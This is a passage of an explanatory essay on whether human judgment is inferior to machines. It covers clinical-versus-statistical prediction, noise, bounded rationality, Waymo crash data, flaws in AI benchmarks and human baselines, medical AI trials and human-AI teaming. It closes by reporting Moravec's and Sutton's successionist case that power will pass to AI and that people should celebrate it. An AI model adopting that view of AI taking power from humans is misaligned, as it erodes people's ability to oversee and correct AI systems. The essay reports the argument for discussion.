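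American judges have taken a similar view. In February 2026 Edith Jones, a federal appeals judge, wrote that the public must not "perceive that federal judges outsource our judgment to AI tools" (Legal Tech Monitor, 2026). According to a March 2026 survey described in Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*, most federal judges use AI in their work, but fewer than 5 percent of those users do so mainly to inform or make decisions.

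A community could still decide to give a machine this authority. Companies can already agree to let an AI platform developed by the American Arbitration Association settle a dispute, and its decision is binding because both sides accepted the procedure. Criminal defendants don't consent to their judge, so a legislature would have to authorise an AI judge for them. The lawmakers would then be answerable for that choice, as long as voters could still remove them and reverse it. Duvenaud's warning about institutions that no longer depend on people is a reason to doubt that voters would always have that power.

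A machine's greater accuracy is little help in cases so close that they could go either way. Posner said of such cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." People could also argue about an AI's decision, but they can ask a human judge to defend the choice as a fellow member of the community that has to live with it.

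## Are human errors defects?

Unlike Posner's close cases, many judgments turn out to be right or wrong. A parolee commits another crime or doesn't, and a student finishes a degree or drops out. Psychologists have spent decades comparing people's predictions of such outcomes with those of simple formulas, most of which could be worked out on paper. The results are the strongest evidence that human judgment is inferior.

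### Clinicians against formulas

Paul Meehl, a University of Minnesota psychologist and therapist, collected the early comparisons in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He distinguished clinical and mechanical methods of making a prediction from the same facts. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* describes the clinical method as thinking the facts over informally and possibly discussing them with colleagues. The mechanical method combines the facts using a fixed procedure, such as an equation. To predict whether a student will drop out, a counsellor might read the student's marks and test scores and form an impression, while a formula would multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results. Meehl found about 20 studies comparing the two methods, and the mechanical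 method did at least as well as the clinicians in all but possibly one.

In 2000, William Grove and four colleagues published a much larger meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. It covered 136 comparisons in medicine, psychology, education and other fields. On average, the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies and clinicians in 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, the two were about equal. Clinicians did worse against the formulas when they had interviewed the person, perhaps because a vivid interview distracted them from better evidence.

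A 10 percent advantage is modest, but a formula that only matches a professional is still preferable in practice, because it costs less than the professional's time. However, people chose which facts went into the formulas and often supplied them, for example by rating how anxious a patient seemed. The studies are therefore good evidence that people are bad at combining information, but not that they are bad at noticing it.

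Meehl also described when a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg can make a better prediction. But clinicians tend to find too many such exceptions, most of which turn out not to matter.

### Bias, noise and the error equation

In their book *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein attribute much of the formulas' success to their consistency. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from the book, uses the example of teams at a shooting arcade. A biased team's shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye, while a noisy team's shots scatter widely. In judgment, bias is error in a consistent direction, and noise is unwanted variation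 between judgments that should agree.

The two combine in a simple equation. Call a judge's average error *b*. The error in any one judgment is then *b* + *d*, where *d* is how far that judgment strays from the judge's own average. Its square is *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*². Over many judgments the values of *d* average out to zero, so the middle term disappears, which leaves:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

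Noise here is the standard deviation, which measures how widely judgments scatter. If an unbiased judge, who is right on average, makes judgments with a standard deviation of 10, the judge's error is 0² + 10² = 100. A rule that is always 5 too high has an error of 5² + 0² = 25, a quarter of the judge's.

Squaring errors makes one big error count for more than several small ones, and it treats overestimates and underestimates alike. That doesn't suit every decision. For example, a doctor who misses a cancer usually does more harm than one who orders an unnecessary scan.

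Kahneman became interested in noise while working with an insurance company. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), he describes giving the company's professionals the same routine cases to price. According to *Noise*, executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but the typical difference was 55 percent of the pair's average. If one underwriter set a premium of 10,000 dollars, another might set 17,600. The company had never noticed because normally only one underwriter sees each case.

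Researchers can measure noise without knowing the right answer, just as someone looking at the back of a target can see the scatter of the shots but not the bull's-eye. They can therefore run a noise audit on criminal sentences, even though nobody knows the correct sentence for each case. *Noise* describes a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges sentenced the same 16 imaginary defendants. The average sentence was 7 years, and two judges chosen at random differed by an average of 3.8 years on the same case.

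strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* explains the book's three types of noise. Level noise arises because some judges are harsher than others overall. Pattern noise arises because judges react differently to particular cases, so that a generally lenient judge may be severe with fraudsters. Occasion noise is one person's inconsistency, as when a radiologist reads the same scan differently on different days. In the sentencing study, level noise and pattern noise were each about 2.4 years, and they combine in the same way as bias and noise:

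2.4² + 2.4² ≈ 3.4²

The total scatter was therefore about 3.4 years.

Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that judges should be interchangeable and give identical sentences in identical cases. This claim is convincing for level noise, since a defendant shouldn't get extra years for being assigned a harsh judge. It is less convincing for pattern noise, because some of that noise may come from considered disagreement about the aims of punishment. A sentencing rule would replace that disagreement with the views of whoever wrote the rule, and sentences would become consistent even if those views were wrong.

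### Beating the expert with a copy of the expert

A formula can even be more accurate than the person whose judgments it is based on. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had used personality test scores to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a formula that predicted the clinician's judgments from the scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. For most of the clinicians, the formula's results were more accurate than the clinician's own judgments.

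The error equation shows how this can happen. Suppose an expert has a bias of 5 and a noise of 10, for an error of 5² + 10² = 125. The formula copies how the expert weighs the evidence on average, so it keeps the bias. But it always gives the same answer for the same facts, while the expert's answer can change when they are tired or have just seen a difficult patient. If the formula removes all the noise, its error is 25.

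The copy also loses any skill that the formula cannot express, such as noticing a broken leg. It beats the expert only if losing that skill reduces accuracy less than removing the expert's noise improves it. This was evidently true in Goldberg's study and many later ones, at least for cases that a few test scores could describe.

Averaging independent judgments reduces noise but not bias. If four unbiased judges, each with a noise of 10, work independently, the average of their judgments has a mean squared error of 100 / 4 = 25, the same as the rule that is always 5 too high. Adding a fifth judge makes the group more accurate than the rule. Averaging four copies of the rule does not help, because all four are 5 too high. An institution can therefore get good judgments from noisy people by consulting several of them, although this costs more.

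Modern AI isn't necessarily as consistent as the formulas. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may give different answers to the same question. Its operators can reduce this variation, but Meehl's evidence concerns fixed formulas and doesn't automatically apply to chatbots.

### Errors that save time and effort

Some psychologists and economists reply that many human errors come from sensible ways of thinking with limited resources. Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel Prize in economics, developed this idea in the 1950s and called it bounded rationality. A perfectly rational person selling a house would work out the probability of every possible future offer. Simon thought real people instead decide on a good enough price and accept the first offer that reaches it. He called this satisficing. The seller sometimes misses a better offer, but avoids a calculation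 that nobody could finish.

Simon had described how people accept less accuracy in exchange for less effort. But in a 2009 paper, *Homo Heuristicus*, Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argued that ignoring information can make predictions more accurate as well as easier.

Their argument uses a relative of the error equation. Anyone who learns from a sample of past cases may learn accidents of that sample, and would have learned something different from another one. The scatter this causes in their predictions is called variance. A flexible method, which takes many factors into account, has little bias but high variance. A simple rule has more bias but less variance, because it has fewer ways to be misled. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which variance falls to a tenth when there are ten times as many cases to learn from:

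| | Bias² | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, few cases | 25 | 9 | 34 |
| Flexible method, few cases | 1 | 64 | 65 |
| Simple rule, ten times as many cases | 25 | 0.9 | 25.9 |
| Flexible method, ten times as many cases | 1 | 6.4 | 7.4 |

The simple rule wins when experience is scarce and loses when it is plentiful.

Gigerenzer's best-known simple rule is "take the best". A person guessing which of two cities is larger starts with the most reliable clue, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. If only one city has a team, the person picks that city and ignores the other clues. Otherwise they move on to the next clue. In 1999 Gigerenzer and two colleagues compared this rule on 20 such problems with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together. Regression did slightly better on the cases it had learned from,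 with 77 percent correct against 75, but on new cases take the best got 71 percent right and regression got 68.

This result supports using simple rules, but people do not always follow their rules consistently. A computer can also apply the take-the-best rule, and it does not get tired. Gigerenzer and Brighton therefore give a good reason to tolerate some bias, but not the 55 percent difference between underwriters.

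Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths offer a more general defence, which can excuse some noise too. They call it resource rationality, meaning the best use of limited time, memory and computation. On their account, the best way to think is the one with the highest value of

expected benefit of the decision − cost of the time and computation it takes

They apply this to anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant starting number to pull people's estimates towards it. Suppose someone starts from a price that is 16 dollars too low, and each second of thought halves the remaining error. The first second improves the estimate by 8 dollars, the next by 4 and the next by 2. If the person values a second of their time at 3 dollars, they should stop after two seconds, with an estimate still 4 dollars too low. People who think this way will show a consistent bias towards the starting number, but the time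 needed to reduce it further would be worth more to them than the added accuracy.

A similar argument applies to noise. Suppose the evidence makes one of two options 70 percent likely to be right. Someone who always chose that option would be right 70 percent of the time. Someone in a hurry might imagine a single outcome and go with that. If each option came to mind as often as it is likely to be right, they would be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of the time, and might answer differently tomorrow. Imagining three outcomes and going with the majority would raise this only to about 61 percent, which may not be worth three times the thought for a small decision.

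Critics worry that this kind of explanation is too easy. A researcher can make almost any mistake look rational by assuming that avoiding it would have taken too much time or effort. The theory needs predictions that could fail, for example that people will adjust further from an anchor when errors are penalized more heavily. A compromise that is good for the thinker may also be bad for someone else. A driver who glances at a phone, for instance, saves a little time but puts much of the risk on cyclists.

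### Short lives, small brains and narrow communication

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) extends this reasoning from particular errors to human intelligence as a whole. He argues that people must solve problems with limited time, computation and communication, and that many of the abilities they admire in themselves are responses to these limits.

People have to learn from little experience, since even a long life provides less than a million hours of it. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not survive long enough to see them all. Language models can make up for slow learning by training on far more text than anyone could read. Because people have less data, they need what researchers call inductive biases, which are factors other than the data that influence what a learner concludes. Such a bias can be an advantage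 because it helps a learner reach likely answers from little evidence.

People break problems into parts because each person has only one brain. A computer can solve any scrambled Rubik's cube in 20 moves or fewer, but Griffiths describes the shortest solutions as a gigantic table with little underlying structure. The fastest human solvers use around 50 moves, but their method is far easier to remember and explain. They work towards intermediate goals, such as completing one side, and the whole method fits into a short booklet.

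Because people cannot copy the contents of one brain into another, they teach, write and form institutions that outlast them. Hinton treats the slowness of this communication as a disadvantage of brains. Griffiths agrees that it is a limit, but thinks it explains why people have language and a culture that accumulates over generations. *Less is More* (2025) similarly suggests treating the brain's limited capacity as a design principle that favours simplicity, rather than as a problem.

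Defenders of the machine comparison can accept all this and still say that machines judge better. Explaining why people make an error doesn't make their answer more accurate. The person who stopped 4 dollars short did so because each second of thought cost 3 dollars. If a second of computation cost a machine one cent, it would be worth continuing for ten steps, until the error was less than 2 cents. A machine with enough data and computing power doesn't need the compromises that suit a brain. Griffiths himself says that AI systems need not share human limits and may therefore lack the traits that come from them.

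This reply is strong where data and computation are plentiful, but sometimes they are scarce. Griffiths mentions cosmology, where there are few observations to learn from, and software that has to adapt to a new user before the user gives up on it. For investment, Gigerenzer and Brighton cite research on the simple rule of dividing money equally among the available funds. With 50 funds, a more sophisticated method would need about 500 years of stock market data to beat this rule reliably. No computer can obtain that data, because the markets have not existed for that long. Machines can also have too little time to compute, as when a self-driving car has to brake.

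Resource rationality gives a good reason to doubt that many of the biases behind people's answers are malfunctions, even where a machine's answers are better. Someone deciding whether to use the machine should care mainly about how good the answers are.

### What the 94 percent figure means

Driving is a good test of whether human errors are defects, because drivers' errors can kill people and governments record the results. Advocates of driverless cars have often said that human error causes 94 percent of crashes, which suggests that removing the human driver would prevent nearly all of them.

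The figure comes from a survey by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), whose researchers investigated 5,470 crashes at the scene between 2005 and 2007. For each crash they usually recorded one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the collision. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015) assigns this reason to the driver in 94 percent of cases, to the vehicle in 2 percent and to the environment in 2 percent. In the driver-related cases, the driver failed to notice something in 41 percent, made a bad decision, such as driving too fast, in 33 percent, and fell asleep or had a similar lapse in 7 percent.

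But the same document describes the critical reason as often the last failure in a chain of events, and warns readers not to interpret it as the cause of the crash. Suppose a driver misjudges a gap while turning across fast traffic at a junction without a signal. The critical reason is the misjudgment. A traffic light or a lower speed limit might also have prevented the crash, but the 94 percent figure would not reflect either.

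The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ignored its own warning when its website stated, in a section promoting automated vehicles, that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error", according to a January 2022 Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, called this use of the number dangerous. In Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022), she explained that her investigators also examine the vehicle, the road and the regulators. If officials blame drivers for nearly everything, they have less reason to fix problems with vehicles, roads and regulation.

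International comparisons support Homendy's view. The United States has more than twice as many road deaths per mile driven as Sweden, which has spent decades designing roads on the assumption that people will make mistakes. Swedes have the same kind of brain as Americans, so biology cannot explain the difference.

Still, drivers' mistakes contribute to most crashes. Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020), which attacks the statistic, accepts that human error plays a major role as the last of many factors. A car that noticed more and never fell asleep could prevent a crash at that last step, even on a badly designed road. The survey can't show whether existing driverless cars do this, because it includes only crashes with human drivers.

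### Driverless cars after 271 million miles

The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human-driven cars in the same areas, adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most:

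| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 expected for human drivers over the same distance. These totals include crashes that were somebody else's fault. The difference is largest at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes instead of an expected 404. A driver at a junction has to divide limited attention between several directions, but a car with sensors on every side avoids this compromise because it can watch them all at once.

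Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes because people don't report about 32 percent of them to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be about 74 percent. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites an independent 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in which Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years.

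Jang used federal reports from several companies for 2021 to 2024 to compare the kinds of crashes that driverless and human-driven cars have. In the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit. Human drivers hit other vehicles as often as they are hit. The ratio would make driverless cars look better than they are if abrupt braking caused them to be hit more often, but Jang found no sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact.

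Jang also found that about half of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers. Nobody inside an empty car can be injured, which explains about 42 percent of the apparent difference in how often a crash causes injury. This affects comparisons of crash severity more than comparisons of crash counts. Waymo points out that its cars' airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments also fell by 82 percent.

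The results cover only surface streets in cities with little snow, and leave out motorways. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths alone. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so even 271 million miles without a fatal crash would be weak evidence about deaths.

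The human crash figures also include people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Waymo has compared its system with a sober, attentive driver in simulations, but it cannot calculate a real crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. Part of its cars' advantage may come from the absence of drunk driving, which is a failing of conduct that most people can avoid without a better brain.

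Cars that drive themselves only some of the time can create new human errors. In 2026 the NTSB found that drivers' overreliance on automation had contributed to two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a system that steers and brakes while the driver is supposed to watch the road. People are bad at staying alert when they have nothing to do, so they are likely to fail when a design depends on their alertness.

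Driverless cars also make errors, and these are more likely to resemble bias than noise. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 9 November. The cars sometimes slowed or stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove past it. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations, one of them while a student was crossing the road. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, millions of times a year by bus drivers' counts, but their mistakes are separate. Waymo's cars run the same software, so one fault can affect the whole fleet.

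Shared software should also make such a fault easier to correct, because the company can update every car at once. Waymo said it had done this by November 2025, but most of the incidents under investigation happened afterwards. NHTSA is now examining whether the repair was inadequate. If it was, the cars were repeating an error made by the people who wrote or tested their software.

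## What do human and machine scores measure?

Waymo's safety figures come from real journeys, but most claims that AI outperforms people are based on tests. People often call a machine "superhuman" when it beats the human baseline on a test. Changing the tasks, the people tested or the scoring rule can change which side wins.

### Which tasks

One of the journalism students interviewed for *Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI* took two and a half hours to write a story, while AI produced three well-organised versions within seconds. The student admitted that AI was better at standardised news writing. But students judged differently when the work depended on knowing a community or on information they could not fully put into a prompt. A test of standard news reports would therefore favour AI, because it would leave out local reporting, which the students might do better.

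Tasks can also be faulty. Landgrebe and Smith describe OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems. OpenAI's team examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions and so made models look worse than they are. This doesn't show that most of the benchmark was faulty, because the team sampled only problems the model had trouble with. The team also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which inflates their scores. The models had probably seen these solutions in training, since the problems were public.

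A machine may also get the right answers for a bad reason. The sceptical essay *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* mentions a system that seemed to recognise skin cancer in photographs. It relied partly on whether a photograph included a ruler, because rulers appeared less often in photographs of harmless tumours.

### Which people

Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in 2025 and concluded that current methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough for reliable comparisons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI's chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how much time they had.

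These details matter because human baselines differ so much. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests the ability to predict the results of scientific experiments, gave scientists questions in their own fields. About 74 percent of them had doctorates. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) recruited native English speakers online and paid each of them 30 pence to read one sentence and answer one question. Each word appeared for 0.4 seconds, and anyone who took more than five seconds to answer got no credit. A language model has the whole sentence available while it answers, so part of any difference may come from the people's memory and speed. But giving each person only one sentence prevented fatigue, which *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes doesn't affect algorithms.

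Incentives affect how fast people work. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) timed people on office tasks and scored them on speed, but it sent poor work back and counted the time spent on corrections. If one worker took more than 1.3 times as long as another, the study recruited a third. Without checks like these, a careless or slow worker could make a machine look much better or worse than it is.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set a much higher standard for the human score. They tested skill at designing AI experiments, with a separate AI agent writing the code for both people and models. They paid 24 experts, who first spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field, and kept only the best expert attempt at each of eight tasks. If three experts attempt a task and their results follow a bell curve, the best result averages about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Anthropic's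 Opus 5.5 still beat the expert baseline, at an average cost of $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, although many researchers now would. The tasks also came with a clear measure of success. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld this measure from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, on four tasks, and the model's score relative to the experts fell by about half. The drop could be due to chance because there were so few tasks, and the experts always had the measure.

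### Which scoring rule

In the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), players face unfamiliar computer games without instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. *VISTA* (2026) gives the official formula for a completed level:

score = (human actions / machine actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

The human figure is roughly the median number of actions taken by first-time players who completed the level. If that figure is 20 and a machine needs 40 actions, the machine scores 25 percent, because the ratio is squared. Without squaring, it would score 50 percent, and if only completion counted, it would score 100 percent.

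The foundation reported that people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1 percent in March 2026. A machine could score 1 percent by failing almost everything, or by completing every level with ten times as many actions as people. The rule also leaves out people who gave up on a level, although a machine that gives up scores zero. But it doesn't count thinking, so a machine can reason for any length of time between moves.

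The scoring rule can also change how fast progress appears. Jaffe and Sherburn's main score measures how much less computing time a model's experiments need to match the experts' result. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts by this measure, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their score had doubled only every 14.6 months when it was based on the quality of the final result alone.

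### Performance and competence

A low score doesn't always mean a lack of ability. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics and psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. Apparently they do expect unsupported objects to fall, and they drop toys because they have poor control of their hands.

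Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines should allow for constraints such as a limited choice of answers. Some image-recognition programs confidently labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but they had to choose from a fixed list of labels. People given the same kind of choice agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict. Other failures persisted in fairer tests. Nine image-recognition networks did little or no better than guessing at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial.

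*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) discusses earlier research which found that people handled grammar better than language models in sentences with nested clauses. Only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen made the comparison fairer by giving the models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better.

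Critics of machines may also compare them with an idealised person. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls this "anthropofabulation". For example, people complain that neural networks can't explain their decisions, but often can't explain their own. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) similarly questions excusing people's grammatical slips as lapses of attention while treating a model's as evidence against its competence.

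The same distinction can protect people from unfair tests. A reader who has only five seconds to answer may understand a sentence and still get the question wrong. But a claim of hidden competence needs evidence, such as a better score when the reader has more time. Hidden competence also matters less to someone who depends on the result. A patient can be harmed when a tired nurse gives the wrong dose, even if the nurse knows the right one.

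### Humanity's First Exam

In the year that AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, leading models still sometimes failed to count how many coffee mugs in a picture had no steam rising from them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) collects 544 questions of this kind, which are easy for people, in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. Four people attempted each original question using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad.

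The Google researchers gave each of 18 models six tries at every question. From these they calculated how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would give 16 correct answers in a row, four for each of the four questions in a family.

| | Single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
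| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |
| People (original questions only) | 90.8% | Not tested |

The best models beat people on a single try, even though the selection of questions favoured people. At least one model had failed each question during development, and the researchers kept a family of questions only if at least three of the four people had solved its original question. People's accuracy was 80.3 percent before the researchers removed questions that people found hard or that had other faults.

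The last column shows that a model can nearly always do a task and still be unreliable. About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the other half came from occasion noise, with the model right on some tries and wrong on others. This unreliability hardly matters to someone who asks one question and can check the answer, but it matters a lot to a company that wants to automate thousands of similar decisions without checking them.

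But the column doesn't show that people are more reliable, because nobody tested them in this way. If a person had a 90.8 percent chance of answering each question correctly, and every answer were independent, the chance of 16 correct answers would be

0.908¹⁶ ≈ 21 percent

The same calculation for GPT-6.2 Astra gives 70 percent, far below its actual 92.4, because it repeatedly misses the same few questions. People may do the same, so the 21 percent is probably too low, but no one knows by how much.

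People and machines also fail at different things. Visual mistakes made up 73 percent of the models' wrong answers, while people did best on the visual questions and worst on those involving mathematics and following rules. A different mix of questions would therefore change the size of the gap between their scores, and perhaps reverse it.

The scores also depend on how researchers treat refusals. Kelly and colleagues count them as failures, which lowers Claude Opus 5.5's result for 16 correct answers from 67.4 to 63 percent. When the same model refused one of Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, they treated the result as missing data.

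### Doctors and AI on the same cases

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reported one of the largest differences in diagnostic accuracy between doctors and AI. They turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises that began with a short description of a patient. The doctor or machine could then ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. Microsoft's system, built on OpenAI's o3 model, diagnosed about 80 percent of the cases correctly. Twenty-one American and British doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, averaged 20 percent on a sample of the cases.

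The choices behind this result all favoured the machine. The journal publishes these cases because they are unusually difficult. None of the patients was healthy, so the test couldn't measure how often the system would find a disease that wasn't there. The doctors were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to specialists, and they had to work without colleagues, textbooks or search engines. The result is good evidence that the system can solve hard written cases, but the doctors' 20 percent score is weak evidence of how well they treat their own patients.

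In a 2024 trial published in *JAMA Network Open*, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave fifty doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. All the doctors could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Because there were only six cases, its lead over the doctors without AI could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30 percentage points.

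In 2025, Robert Korom and colleagues studied real care at Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health, in a joint project with OpenAI. During visits, a program based on GPT-4o read some clinicians' notes and warned them of possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 visits, and independent doctors reviewed a sample of them. Their reviews suggested that clinicians with the program made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study found no clear difference between the groups in how many patients later said they felt better. It also can't show how the program would do without a clinician, because the program relied on what the clinician had asked, seen and written down.

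Patients who consult a chatbot directly have to decide what to tell it. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems to assess. Language models that read the full descriptions named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People who used the same models did so in less than 35 percent, no better than people who used a search engine or another method they chose. The chatbot users often left out important details or missed the right suggestion in the reply.

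All four studies used models released between 2023 and 2025, and newer models may be better at asking patients for missing information. But scores on complete written cases do not measure that ability.

### When people and AI work together

The doctors in Goh's trial gained little from access to a system that outscored them, which is a common result. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combinations tended to lose accuracy in decision tasks and did better when creating something, such as a text or an image. Working together also tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

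An invented example shows why. Suppose an AI system gets 90 of 100 diagnoses right, and a doctor reviews them all. The doctor corrects 5 of the 10 mistakes but also overrules 8 correct diagnoses. The final result is

90 + 5 − 8 = 87 correct

If the doctor would have got 75 right alone, the AI has improved the doctor's score, but the two together have still done worse than the AI would have done alone. As with Meehl's formulas, the person improves on the machine's results only by knowing when to overrule it.

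How people and AI divide the work can make a large difference. In a 2025 trial by Selin Everett and colleagues, 70 clinicians used a chatbot designed to compare its own assessment with theirs and point out disagreements. Clinicians using the chatbot scored 82 to 85 percent, depending on who gave an opinion first, compared with 75 percent for those using ordinary resources. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, AI sorted the scans by risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the riskiest scans and one read the rest. Results published in 2025 showed that clinics using AI found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings than those screening without it. Both trials compared people with and without AI, so they don't show whether AI alone would have done better.

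People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025 the research organisation METR asked 16 experienced programmers to do some tasks with AI and others without it. They took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 percent faster. In February 2026 METR reported that newer tools were probably saving programmers time, but that it was struggling to measure how much because many programmers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI. If this continues, researchers may find it hard to measure how well people work without it.

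### Tests that steer development

Researchers usually call a problem solved when a machine working alone beats people working alone. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that this standard steers AI towards replacing people. Developers compete to raise the scores that other researchers watch. If those scores measure only what a machine does alone, developers have little reason to build systems that ask good questions, admit uncertainty or help their users learn. The paper cites a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and others, which found that the most accurate AI isn't always the best teammate, because people may find it harder to predict when it will fail.

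A proposed first test would use real software problems. Some programmers would work alone, some would work with AI at the same time, and others would take turns with it. AI would also work alone. Researchers would measure the quality and speed of the work, whether programmers knew when to trust the AI, and how well they could solve new problems without it afterwards.

Tests of human-AI teams cost more than running a model on a list of questions, and the results depend on how skilled the participants are at using AI. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want to keep tests of machines alone for quick screening, and they agree that driverless cars need such tests. Governments also need them for safety, because testing only teams can't show whether AI could carry out a cyberattack or speed up AI research without human help.

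Benchmarks plausibly influence what developers build, but it is less clear how much changing them would slow the replacement of workers. Employers would still save money by replacing people, whatever researchers chose to measure. A test of human-AI teams might even encourage them to do so, because it could show that the AI does better alone. Kulveit and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also scoring what people learn and how much control they feel they have. An employer who cares only about output could ignore those scores, but a school or a hospital that trains doctors would have good reason to use them.

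## Does greater ability make a being matter more?

Test scores and forecasts about jobs or power cannot show that machines should replace humanity, so successionists need an argument about value.

### The case for a successor

Hans Moravec gave successionism its most appealing image in *Mind Children*, where he described intelligent machines as the offspring of human minds. They would work for people for a while, then leave like grown children to seek their own fortunes while their aged parents faded away. He thought very little need be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about their makers. Parents usually hope their children will do better than they did, and few see that as a defeat.

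Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn by trial and error, thinks succession will happen whether or not people like it. He gave Patel this argument in an interview:

1. No government or organisation represents a single human point of view, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
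3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to people who have augmented themselves with it. He thinks people can choose to regard AIs as their offspring and celebrate them, or as strangers and be horrified, and he recommends pride. He says that from the universe's point of view, living things have so far copied themselves without understanding how they work, and now designed minds will design others. He also warns humans against feeling entitled to a future that suits them because they were here first.

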